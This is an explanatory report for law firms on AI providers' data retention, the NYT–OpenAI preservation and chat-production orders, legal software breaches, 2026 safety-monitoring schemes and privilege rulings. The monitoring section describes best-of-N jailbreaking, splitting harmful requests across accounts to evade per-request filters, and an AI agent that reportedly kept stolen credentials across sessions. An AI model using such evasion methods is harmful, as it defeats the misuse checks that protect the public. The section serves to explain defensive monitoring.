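Wang's written order contained no exceptions, but she clarified at the May hearing that it excluded ChatGPT Enterprise. Zero data retention (ZDR) traffic was also unaffected because, according to OpenAI, the company had not stored the text and so had nothing to preserve.

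This distinction matters to a law firm because OpenAI had also made promises to its ordinary API customers. It told the court that its commitments to them, including deleting logs after 30 days, were "ironclad". The order overrode the deletion promise at once, as OpenAI's terms allowed. ZDR held up better because it prevented a copy from being stored, rather than relying on a promise to delete it later.

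The case does not guarantee that ZDR will protect data from court orders. Wang told OpenAI to keep data it would otherwise have deleted, and nobody asked her to make OpenAI record text it had never stored. OpenAI's explanation also applied only to endpoints that work under ZDR, not to the uploaded files and search indexes that OpenAI keeps even in a ZDR project.

### How the duty ended and what OpenAI still holds

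On 9 October, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers to end OpenAI's duty to preserve new data. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from that duty as of 26 September.

Under the agreement, OpenAI must keep preserving the data it had already set aside, except for text from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving data from accounts linked to more than 80 web domains that the publishers named, most of them news sites, wherever the users are. The publishers can ask to add more domains. OpenAI's general duty to preserve relevant evidence also continues.

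OpenAI describes the remaining store as "limited historical" user data from April to September 2025. The data starts before the order, presumably because chats deleted in mid-April had not yet been erased when Wang ruled. OpenAI says only a small, audited team of legal and security staff can open the store, and only to meet legal obligations.

The agreement gives no date for deleting this data, and the lawsuit continues. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in November 2026 the parties were waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which decides claims without a trial.

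### The order to hand over 20 million chats

Preserving data is different from giving it to an opponent. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was not handing the preserved chats to anyone at that time. The chats it did have to hand over came from an older collection kept in the ordinary course of business. They were a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The sample contained nothing from Enterprise, Edu, Business (the new name for Team) or the API.

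The publishers first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion chats, then asked the court for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. Both sides wanted a sample because OpenAI keeps old chats in compressed form and cannot search their text until it unpacks them. OpenAI also ran the chats through software that removes names, contact details, passwords and similar identifiers.

OpenAI then wanted to search the sample for chats connected with the publishers' articles and produce only those, but the publishers wanted the whole sample. Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November, and in December she extended the production to a group of other plaintiffs in the combined litigation.

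In its appeal to Stein, OpenAI (2025) argued that removing identifiers does not remove private content. A chat about someone's immigration status or finances remains private without the name, and OpenAI said some of the chats were privileged. It also accused the court of inconsistency because Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure. The Times had claimed journalists' privilege over those logs, while the ChatGPT users had no chance to object.

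OpenAI's alternative would have exposed far fewer people. The publishers estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of chats had a specific connection with their works, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed to find these chats with search terms and software that looks for runs of words taken from the articles. For the rest, the publishers would have received data about how people used ChatGPT, but not the text of the chats.

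The publishers had a good reason to want the other chats too. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, an American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and the company points to uses of ChatGPT that have nothing to do with newspapers. A chat about a recipe is therefore evidence for the defence, and the publishers wanted to examine such chats themselves. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) adds that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete.

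Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that the decision was "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", the only test he applied because he was reviewing a magistrate judge's decision. He thought Wang had taken users' privacy seriously and that three safeguards protected it: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifiers, and a protective order. He found the chats relevant even if they contained none of the publishers' work, because they could bear on fair use. He also found no authority requiring Wang to choose the least intrusive method.

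OpenAI had relied on an earlier case, SEC v. Rajaratnam, in which an appeals court insisted on careful protection for the privacy of people whose calls the government had recorded. Stein distinguished that case because the recordings came from secret and possibly illegal wiretaps. ChatGPT's users had given their text to OpenAI voluntarily, and nobody disputed that OpenAI had stored it lawfully.

That reasoning suits legal work less well than it suits users who type in their own secrets, because the person whose secrets are at stake is often not the user. If a lawyer pasted the dismissed employee's draft statement into ChatGPT, the colleague whose illness it mentions gave OpenAI nothing. Removing the names would not help her much, since anyone who knew the workplace could recognise her from a year of described meetings. The practical risk to her is small, because the publishers' lawyers are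 unlikely to know the workplace and the protective order binds them. The firm would still have disclosed her illness to strangers without being able to prevent it.

The first of Stein's three safeguards, the limit of 20 million logs, lasted about two months. The publishers had accepted that number but reserved the right to ask for more, and on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, as quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI copyright cases, required the two sides to agree on a way to remove identifiers from these logs too. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing books and articles.

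The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, saying it had hidden and destroyed evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They said an OpenAI employee's testimony contradicted what the company had told them about its ability to search its data. OpenAI had told the court a year earlier that it had never deleted data in response to the litigation. A provider in this position has a strong incentive to keep more data than its policies require, because a court may later treat routine deletion as misconduct.

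### What a law firm on each kind of account faced

| Account | Text that OpenAI would normally have deleted while the order applied | Possible inclusion in the 20 million chats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus or Pro | OpenAI kept it | Yes, for chats from December 2022 to November 2024 |
| ChatGPT Team | OpenAI kept it | No |
| ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu | OpenAI deleted it within 30 days of the customer's deletion | No |
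| API without ZDR | OpenAI kept it beyond the usual 30 days | No |
| API endpoints under ZDR | OpenAI had not stored it | No |

Suppose a sole practitioner in New York pasted a witness statement into ChatGPT Plus in June 2025 and deleted the chat the same afternoon. OpenAI would normally have deleted the text by the end of July. Under the October agreement, it has to keep the text, with no end date. If the lawyer had told the client that OpenAI deletes everything within 30 days, that statement became untrue without either of them doing anything.

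The agreement no longer requires OpenAI to preserve the chat of a solicitor who did the same in London. The exemption depends on where the request came from, not on where the lawyer practises or the client lives. If the solicitor had sent the statement from a New York hotel, OpenAI would have to keep it.

Deleting chats promptly did protect people from the other order. A consumer chat that a lawyer deleted in 2023 was no longer in the collection from which OpenAI drew the 20 million, while one left in the chat history could end up in the sample. With 20 million chats drawn from tens of billions, the chance for any single conversation was well under 1%, but a lawyer with hundreds of stored conversations had a larger chance that at least one was included.

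The preservation order applied to firms on the Team plan even though they had commercial terms. On the Enterprise plan, chats the firm had not deleted stayed in its account, and an opponent in a lawsuit could demand them from the firm.

The order could also affect a law firm with no OpenAI account if the firm used software built on OpenAI's API. OpenAI's court filing named Harvey and Hebbia, another product for legal and financial work, as examples of such software. Whether OpenAI kept a firm's text depended on its contract with the software company. Harvey reportedly requires ZDR from its model providers, which would have kept its requests out of the preserved data as long as it used eligible endpoints. If a firm's supplier had no such agreement, OpenAI may still have the firm's text, and only the supplier can tell the firm whether it does.

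### The files left open at Filevine

ZDR would have protected a firm from the preservation order, but it does not cover the copies in the firm's legal software, which can be far more extensive than anything a model provider receives.

Filevine makes case-management software for law firms. When it announced an AI assistant in May 2025, it advertised that lawyers could chat with "100% of their matter data". Utah Business' *Filevine unveils new groundbreaking AI legal assistant* (2025) reproduces the company's list of this data, which includes internal notes, emails and texts, messages from clients, witness details, deposition files, medical and insurance data, and the history of settlement negotiations. An assistant that can search all of this is more useful to a lawyer than one that sees a single document, but a flaw in such a system can also expose much more than a single prompt.

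The security researcher Alex Schapiro found a flaw in Filevine on 27 October 2025 and immediately emailed the company's security team. In *How I Reverse Engineered a Billion-Dollar Legal AI Tool* (2025), published in early December, he reports that he obtained full administrator access without any authentication and could access more than 100,000 confidential files.

Filevine allowed Schapiro to publish his findings. He asked readers not to hold the flaw against the company because, he said, large companies routinely have such problems and often pay the person who finds one to sign a confidentiality agreement. If he is right, legal software exposes files more often than public reports show. A firm that avoids every supplier with a published flaw may then end up with one that is better at hiding its flaws.

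His report shows that the files were open, but not that a criminal took them. The number of files also doesn't show how many clients were affected or how sensitive each document was. The failure was in the software around the model, so the files would have been just as exposed if the model provider had stored nothing. A lawyer who checked the provider's retention terms would have learned nothing about this risk, even if the terms were excellent.

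The OpenAI litigation had safeguards that an unsecured file store lacks. A judge heard arguments about privacy, OpenAI removed identifiers, and a protective order limited what the recipients could do with the data. Someone who finds an unsecured file store gets the complete documents, including names, and the client may never learn of it.

### An intruder in the tools that move case files

DocketWise, which makes case software for immigration lawyers, had an intruder in its data migration pipeline starting in September 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *When Your Legal Tech Vendor Gets Breached*. Companies use such a pipeline to move records from one system to another, for example when a firm changes software, and the copies in it are easy to overlook. The lawyers who used DocketWise learned of the intrusion in early April 2026, about seven months after it began.

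The breach exposed the personal information of 116,666 people. Customers use DocketWise for asylum applications, deportation defence and visa petitions, which involve passport data and Social Security numbers. An asylum application may also describe why the applicant fears a particular government or group. Unlike a password, that account can't be changed after a leak, and its exposure can endanger the applicant or relatives who stayed behind.

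A firm that reviews only the settings of its main case system could easily miss copies in a migration tool, a backup, an exported folder or a former supplier's account.

The dismissed employee's statement might instead be in a case system whose supplier has ZDR with OpenAI. If the lawyer asks for a chronology and OpenAI processes the text through an eligible endpoint, OpenAI's logs will contain no record of the statement for a court to order preserved. The case system will still hold the original and the chronology, which repeats most of it. Both may also be in the firm's email and backups. A court could order the software supplier to preserve its copies, just as Wang ordered OpenAI to, and an intruder who reached any one copy could read most or all of the statement.

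The firm can reduce these copies only through its own deletion schedule and its contract with the software supplier. Before closing the employee's file, it would first have to check that no pending lawsuit requires the firm to keep her statement, then ask the supplier which backups, search indexes and migration tools still hold it and when each copy expires.

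## Safety monitoring and zero data retention: the 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

Providers also keep customers' text to detect misuse of their models. In June 2026 Anthropic made this a condition of using its strongest models, even for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR). Many regulated businesses found this hard to accept, and within three months Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a system in which the customer stores the text and software checks it for misuse. Such a system can stop a provider's staff from reading client documents, but it requires a law firm to keep a log that it did not have to keep before.

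### From the June rule to the November beta

The rule applies to what Anthropic calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines them as a "substantial step up" from earlier models, with a higher risk if misused. The first two were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners. From 9 June, Anthropic required all prompts and answers for both models to be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered either model.

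Older models kept their existing terms, and a firm could limit the new retention rule to part of its account. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, customers of Anthropic's own platform can turn on retention for one workspace and keep zero data retention in the others. Microsoft Foundry customers need a separate Azure subscription to do this. A firm could therefore use Fable 5 for research on published law and an older model for client files, provided its lawyers kept the two apart.

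Customers of Amazon Bedrock received conflicting accounts of where their text would go. AWS warned in its launch post that once customers opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary." Anthropic's help page said that text retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a critique by the security firm Securosis, suggested that both could be true if the text sat in Amazon's storage and Anthropic's reviewers read it there. That would do little to reassure a lawyer, because the duty of confidentiality depends on who can read a document as well as where it is stored.

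Securosis also objected to how AWS introduced the change. AWS gave security teams no notice, although anyone with the right access key could switch on sharing for a whole account with one command. AWS did not publish the rule that blocks this command until after the launch. Three days later Anthropic had both models withdrawn because of an unrelated US export control directive, and they returned later.

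Anthropic expected to lose business over the retention rule. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and it saw a particular danger if competitors did not adopt a similar rule.

OpenAI did not follow, announcing on 19 August that it would continue to offer ZDR and was testing a monitoring system called Private Safety Processing (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). On 1 September Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside a new model, Claude Fable 5.1 (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Eligible customers could have ZDR on the Fable models until EFS was ready.

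AWS changed its terms at the same time. In its launch post for Fable 5.1, AWS said that its own personnel would review retained text, that the text would stay within AWS, and that using the model did not require sharing the text with Anthropic. AWS documentation now applies the same terms to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2.

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic designated Fable 5.2 a Covered Model on 9 November, so 30-day retention is still the default. A firm can avoid this in two ways, but both require Anthropic or the cloud platform to accept the firm as eligible.

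Some customers have temporary ZDR for their own internal business applications. On Bedrock, this arrangement is due to end for Fable 5 and 5.1 on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep all text sent to those models for up to 30 days for automated checks. A firm that relies on temporary ZDR there needs to arrange its own storage under EFS by that date or accept that AWS will hold a copy.

The other way is EFS. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) described the release as a public beta for eligible organisations. It covers Anthropic's own platform, the AWS version of that platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, but not yet Microsoft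 Foundry.

Anthropic had aimed to make EFS broadly available in the autumn but has not done so, since completing the application form on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page does not guarantee access. A sole practitioner whom Anthropic turns down can still use Fable 5.2, but only with a copy kept for 30 days.

### What a check of single requests can miss

Before 2026, safety systems for ZDR customers examined each request separately and then discarded it. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that this no longer works for their strongest models, because an attacker can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

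Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or which security tools can detect it. A student or a network administrator might ask any of these questions, but together they may be preparation for a break-in. If the attacker also spreads the questions over three accounts, a system can detect the pattern only by comparing the accounts.

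Another of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If a filter stops 99.5% of such attempts, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one of 500 versions gets through is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Software can easily detect the attack by comparing all 500 versions, since legitimate users rarely send so many variations of one question, but it can't make that comparison if it has only the successful version.

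Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and the use of stolen credentials is hard to detect without a record of normal traffic. If someone steals a paralegal's access key and uses it to plan attacks, the law firm has as much interest in finding out as Anthropic does. Pogorelec cites an Anthropic report on an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

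These examples are convincing evidence that detection needs some kind of memory. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, made the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), saying that a system cannot detect behaviour over time without some memory. The examples do not establish that the provider has to own that memory, or that its employees have to read it. Anthropic effectively accepted this when it designed EFS. Neither company's announcement gives figures for how many attacks this kind of monitoring has stopped, so it is difficult to say how much a customer's loss of confidentiality would improve safety.

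### When a lawyer's work resembles an attack

Suppose a lawyer is defending a man accused of breaking into a hospital's network. On Monday she asks the model to explain the software flaw described in the prosecution's expert report. On Wednesday she asks how the remote access program found on her client's laptop works. The following week she asks which security products would have detected it, because the hospital says it had one of them. Her questions match Houze's pattern almost exactly, even though asking them is part of her job.

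A filter that checks each request separately might let all of this lawyer's questions through, but a system that compares requests over several weeks is more likely to flag them. The improvement that helps catch attackers therefore also makes the lawyer more likely to be mistaken for one. The same could happen in a terrorism case about a biological weapon, or when a firm advises a company after a recent cyberattack. Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero* also predicts that some types of legal work will trigger more reviews than others, and advises each organisation to weigh the risk against the benefit.

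Under the June rule, Anthropic staff could read the lawyer's prompts after a flag, and those prompts might include her client's account of what he did and her view of the weak points in his defence. Anthropic limited the risk by restricting staff access and keeping a tamper-proof log of every review. The log discourages staff from reading prompts out of curiosity and helps any later investigation, but it cannot undo the disclosure once a reviewer has read a confession.

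Anthropic can also keep flagged text beyond the 30 days, because it exempts such text from automatic deletion. The documents that most need protection in a criminal case are therefore more likely than others to be read by a person and to stay in storage.

AWS's new terms reduce the number of companies involved, but people outside the lawyer's firm can still read the text. AWS already handles the text to run the model, which is a reason to prefer it to Anthropic as the reviewer. However, the client may never have agreed to let AWS employees read anything.

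The defence lawyer can avoid the conflict by using an older model that does not require data retention. She then loses what the stronger model would have added, which may be little for a chronology but a good deal for a technical expert report. An opponent with access to EFS would not have to make that choice.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work

In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company acknowledges that strict rules govern who may see certain information, and gives privileged legal material as an example. Its solution is to let the customer's own staff do the reading. If the defence lawyer's firm joined EFS, her requests would go through these steps:

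1. She sends a question to Claude. Safety classifiers check it immediately, as they do for other customers.
2. The question and the answer go into storage in the firm's own cloud account, such as an Amazon S3 bucket. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the text has arrived there.
3. Monitoring software reads a rolling window of the stored text. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of leaked credentials. Anthropic runs this software for customers of its own platform. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs it and the text stays within that company's environment.
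4. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains neither prompts nor answers.
5. The firm's security staff collect the report, find the relevant requests in the firm's log and ask the lawyer what she was working on.

The firm can do the last step better than Anthropic because it knows that the lawyer has a client charged with hacking. But the design also relies on the customer to investigate itself, which works well against a thief, a rogue employee or an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but less well if the people who run the company are the attackers. The eligibility check presumably exists partly for this reason, and Anthropic can still block requests as they arrive.

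Customers can encrypt the stored text with their own keys, but this does not stop the monitoring software from reading it. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* describes how such keys work in its business products generally. The customer creates the key in its own cloud account, Anthropic uses it, and the cloud provider logs each use. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* includes a step in which the customer gives Anthropic access to the key. The firm can therefore control and track access, but it is not the only party able to decrypt the text.

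Anthropic presented customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as three separate options. A firm that sets up its own storage should therefore confirm that it has also chosen automated review, because membership of the programme alone may not rule out human readers. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the firm pays its cloud provider for storage and for each read by the monitoring software.

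### How Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI offers customers a choice of two places to keep the text. Under ZDR, it stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. Under the second option, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the text encrypted, and the customer controls the keys, of which OpenAI's staff have no copy.

In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related requests. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. In the hacking case, OpenAI might learn that an account at a law firm had produced a serious cybersecurity alert, without seeing the lawyer's questions. OpenAI uses that information to decide whether to act against the account. The firm can investigate the alert in its own systems and, if it wants to appeal, can send OpenAI some of the text.

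An alert's category and severity can reveal something about a firm's work. If a small firm is known to have one hacking case, someone who sees an alert labelled "cyber" could guess what its lawyers are asking about. The alert reveals much less than the text would, and few lawyers would refuse a service because of it, but a firm should not say that it reveals nothing.

| | Default for Claude Fable 5.2 | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
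|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud platform | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who controls the keys | The company that stores the text, unless the customer has arranged its own | The customer, which lets the monitoring software use them | The customer |
| Who receives an alert | The company that reviews the text | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity |
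| Who can read flagged text | Approved reviewers outside the firm | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares the text |

Two questions that matter to lawyers are still hard to answer about these designs. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it also learns that a Safety Case exists. OpenAI did not explain in August how its software can read text encrypted with keys that its staff do not have, but promised a technical white paper for September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that outsiders could not check the claim that nobody at OpenAI reads the text until the paper appeared. Gogia thought the design was perfectly feasible and that verifying it was the difficult part.

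Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, called the field an open area of exploration in the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. He proposed special hardware and encryption that give customers technical guarantees about who can access their data. He listed appeals and software updates among the remaining challenges. Updates are a challenge because the provider may be running a newer version of the monitoring program than the one the customer checked.

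### What a provider can still demand or withdraw

Anthropic reserves the right to change or withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement for reasons that include misuse. It can also designate more models as Covered Models, and the retention rule then applies to them on every platform. OpenAI's Safety Retention terms similarly let it suspend ZDR for a customer during an investigation of severe risk. A firm that builds its procedures around one model therefore needs a second model that its lawyers can switch to at short notice.

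If AWS's systems detect a possible violation, AWS may email questions about the customer's use of Bedrock to the account's registered address. It can suspend access if the customer does not respond or fails to comply with the applicable terms or policies. At many firms the registered address belongs to someone in the IT department, who may not realise that a full answer would disclose a client's business.

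An appeal to OpenAI raises the same difficulty. The best evidence that the defence lawyer was preparing for trial is the text of her questions, but she would normally need her client's informed consent to send it to OpenAI, even if her account is at risk. She could instead confirm only that she represents a defendant in a public prosecution for hacking, which the court record already shows. OpenAI has not said whether that would be enough.

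### How the legal industry responded

The published reactions come mainly from companies that sell to lawyers, rather than from law firms. In Anthropic's announcement of EFS, a supplier to "leading legal and professional teams" welcomed the prospect of using the strongest models without the provider retaining customers' data. In another statement, a firm with regulated client work said the safeguards would let it use AI in parts of the business where it previously could not. Anthropic chose both statements, and they date from before EFS was available, so they are evidence of demand but not of whether the system works.

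Under the June rule, a legal software supplier such as Harvey, which reportedly insists on ZDR from its model providers, could not offer Fable 5 on the standard terms without making an exception. The temporary arrangement did not automatically solve this, because it covers a customer's internal applications, which do not include a product that processes documents for hundreds of law firms. Anthropic allows certain products to pass ZDR on to their own eligible business customers under separately agreed terms. A law firm that sees Fable 5.2 in its legal software should ask the supplier whether it has such an agreement and whether the firm qualifies.

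Large financial institutions had the most visible influence on the design. Anthropic says it consulted more than 100 customers, including some in law, but the group it describes in most detail represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. A small criminal defence practice may handle the material most likely to trigger a flag, yet have no security team to read a Safety Case and no cloud engineer to set up the storage. Leben's concern that sole practitioners cannot obtain enterprise terms is especially relevant here.

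### Whether "zero retention" still describes the arrangement

The phrase "zero data retention" was never exact. Under its earlier ZDR agreements, Anthropic could store text to comply with the law or combat misuse, and it kept the results of its safety classifiers. But those agreements did not require anyone to keep a log of prompts and answers in ordinary use, and EFS does. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, although in their own cloud accounts and under their own retention policies.

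EFS qualifies as "zero data retention" once the text has reached the customer's storage, if the term means that the provider keeps no copy. A client who takes it to mean that no copy remains is wrong, because the customer still has one. Gogia said similarly of OpenAI's system that ZDR had moved the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it.

The location of the log has legal consequences. In the OpenAI copyright case, the preservation order did not affect ZDR traffic because there was nothing to preserve. Under a similar order, Anthropic would still have no stored text from an EFS customer to preserve. But the customer holds its own log, so the duty to preserve evidence applies to it, and an opponent in a lawsuit can request it.

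However, a firm that holds its own log learns of any demand for it directly and can raise privilege itself, rather than relying on a provider to notify it and object. For a lawyer worried mainly about compelled disclosure, this is better than having Anthropic or AWS keep the data for 30 days.

The log also combines text that law firms usually keep apart. A firm that acts for two competitors may bar each team from the other's files, but a single store of prompts would contain extracts from both. Security staff who review alerts could read both sets of extracts, and so could an intruder who got into the store. Storing each sensitive case separately would reduce the risk, but software that monitored only one case at a time would miss patterns across cases. If a protective order requires the firm to destroy documents when a case ends, the firm also has to find and delete the passages that its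 lawyers pasted into prompts.

A firm using EFS with all three options could accurately tell a client that the model provider keeps no copy after transfer, that the firm keeps a copy for a stated number of days, and that software run by a named company scans that copy for misuse.

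## Whether sending text to a chatbot ends legal privilege: Heppner and Munir

A law firm that keeps its own log of prompts can claim privilege when an opponent asks for the log, but the claim fails if sending the text to an AI company already ended the privilege. Judges began to rule on whether sending text this way ends privilege in early 2026, and their rulings conflict.

On 10 February, a federal judge in New York allowed prosecutors to read what a defendant had written to Claude. The same day, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman who was representing herself to disclose how she had used ChatGPT. Nine days later, an English tribunal published a decision in which it remarked that putting confidential papers into ChatGPT waives privilege. None of the three decided whether a lawyer who uses a model under commercial terms loses privilege.

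### The documents Heppner made with Claude

In October 2025 a grand jury charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with fraud. Prosecutors allege that he cheated investors in GWG Holdings out of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. FBI agents searched his home when he was arrested and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude.

Heppner had created the documents after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target of the investigation. His lawyers said the documents outlined what he might argue about the facts and the law. The lawyers had not told him to use Claude. They claimed privilege because he had typed in things he learned from them, had meant to use the results to get their advice, and had later shared the contents with them. The prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until the judge ruled.

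In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the government at a hearing on 10 February and gave written reasons a week later. He knew of no earlier case on the question.

### Why the privilege claim failed

For attorney-client privilege to apply, Rakoff required that a communication be between a client and a lawyer, be confidential, and be made for the purpose of legal advice. He found that Heppner's documents failed at least two of these requirements and perhaps all three.

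Claude is not a lawyer, so the documents did not record communications between a client and a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that this alone was enough to reject the privilege claim.

Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, mainly because of the privacy policy that Claude's users accept. As he read it, Anthropic collected prompts and answers, used them for training and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, and in connection with disputes or litigation even without a subpoena. He quoted Judge Stein's January finding, in the OpenAI copyright case, that users have no substantial privacy interest in chats they voluntarily gave to a company that keeps them in the normal course of business. Stein, however, was deciding whether publishers could see chats with the identifiers removed and under a protective order, which is a smaller step than giving prosecutors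 a defendant's own documents.

Rakoff thought the purpose of the exchanges was a closer question, because Heppner said he had used Claude to prepare to talk to his lawyers. If they had told him to do so, Rakoff wrote, Claude "might arguably" have worked like a trained professional who acts as a lawyer's agent. He cited *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 decision that extended privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Since Heppner had acted on his own, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself. Rakoff noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer and that the user should consult one. Such a disclaimer is weak evidence of what a user wants, but the claim had already failed because no lawyer took part in the exchanges.

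Heppner later gave the material to his lawyers, but this did not help his claim, because a document that is not privileged in the client's hands does not become privileged when the client gives it to a lawyer.

The most worrying passage for clients is a footnote on waiver. Heppner's lawyers had suggested in passing that the documents contained information they had given him. Rakoff answered that even if that information was privileged, Heppner had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, as he would have by sharing it with any other outsider. If a client pastes her lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot to have it explained, her opponent could therefore argue that neither the chat nor the email itself is privileged. Rakoff did not say how far such a waiver would extend.

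Commercial terms would have helped Heppner only with confidentiality. National Law Review says the ruling depended on two facts, the consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and argues that changing either would change the analysis. But a client who consults a model on her own initiative under commercial terms is still not communicating with a lawyer, and Rakoff treated that as enough to decide the matter.

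Better terms may not fully settle even the confidentiality question. Clark Hill's *Pause Before You Prompt* points out that enterprise versions may have similar disclosure clauses. Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms, for example, allowed disclosure when the law required it, but unlike the policy Rakoff read, they did not permit voluntary disclosure whenever a dispute arose.

### The separate ruling on work product

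Heppner had a better argument for work product protection. Rakoff was willing to assume that Heppner had prepared the documents with the prosecution in mind. He still rejected the claim, because neither Heppner's lawyers nor anyone acting at their request had prepared the documents, and because the documents did not reveal the lawyers' strategy. The lawyers conceded that the documents had affected their strategy afterwards but had not reflected it when Heppner wrote them.

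Rakoff reasoned that the protection exists to give lawyers a private space to think. A magistrate judge in the same district had taken a broader view in *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), which protected a plaintiff's messages to a man who was her lawyer and later her husband. That judge did not require proof that he was acting as her lawyer at the time or that another lawyer had directed the work. Rakoff was not bound by the decision and disagreed with it.

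McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) calls this part of Heppner surprising. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) cites a 2025 civil case from the same district, *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, in which a magistrate judge reached the opposite conclusion on work product. The text of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3) supports the critics. It protects documents that a "party or its representative" prepares for litigation, so documents a party prepares without a lawyer's involvement can qualify.

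Heppner could not use that rule in a criminal case. The criminal rules contain a comparable protection for documents that a defendant makes while preparing a defence, but it only limits what prosecutors can request from him before trial. Rakoff held that it did not apply because the FBI had seized the documents under a search warrant, whose validity Heppner's lawyers did not challenge. The work product ruling is therefore a poor guide to ordinary civil lawsuits, where the opposing party cannot get a search warrant.

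### Warner and the question of who is likely to get the text

Sohyon Warner was suing the company Gilbarco and had been representing herself since her lawyers withdrew. Gilbarco asked the court to make her hand over everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused.

Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti's first reason was that Gilbarco's request was late. The period for gathering evidence had ended on 5 December 2025, and Gilbarco filed on 23 December without showing good cause for the delay. As alternative reasons, he found that the material was irrelevant, or so marginal that the request was disproportionate, and that Rule 26(b)(3) protected it. He held that a person without a lawyer can claim work product protection for herself.

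Gilbarco argued that Warner had waived work product protection by using ChatGPT. Patti replied that this protection, unlike attorney-client privilege, is lost only if the text goes to an adversary or is likely to reach one. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons", even though people may be running them behind the scenes.

Describing ChatGPT as a tool is too simple, because OpenAI may store the text and let staff read some of it. But Patti's conclusion does not depend on that description. Even if Warner disclosed her drafts to OpenAI, the company was not her opponent, and nothing suggested that it would pass them to Gilbarco.

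Rakoff relied on the fact that the tool kept the text and used it for training, and Above the Law objects that Patti ignored this. An opponent could subpoena the stored text, but if that possibility alone counted as disclosure to an adversary, a litigant would also lose protection for drafts in her webmail account. A model trained on a draft might in theory repeat part of it to someone else. To find waiver on that ground under Patti's test, a court would need evidence that the model was likely to repeat the text to the opponent.

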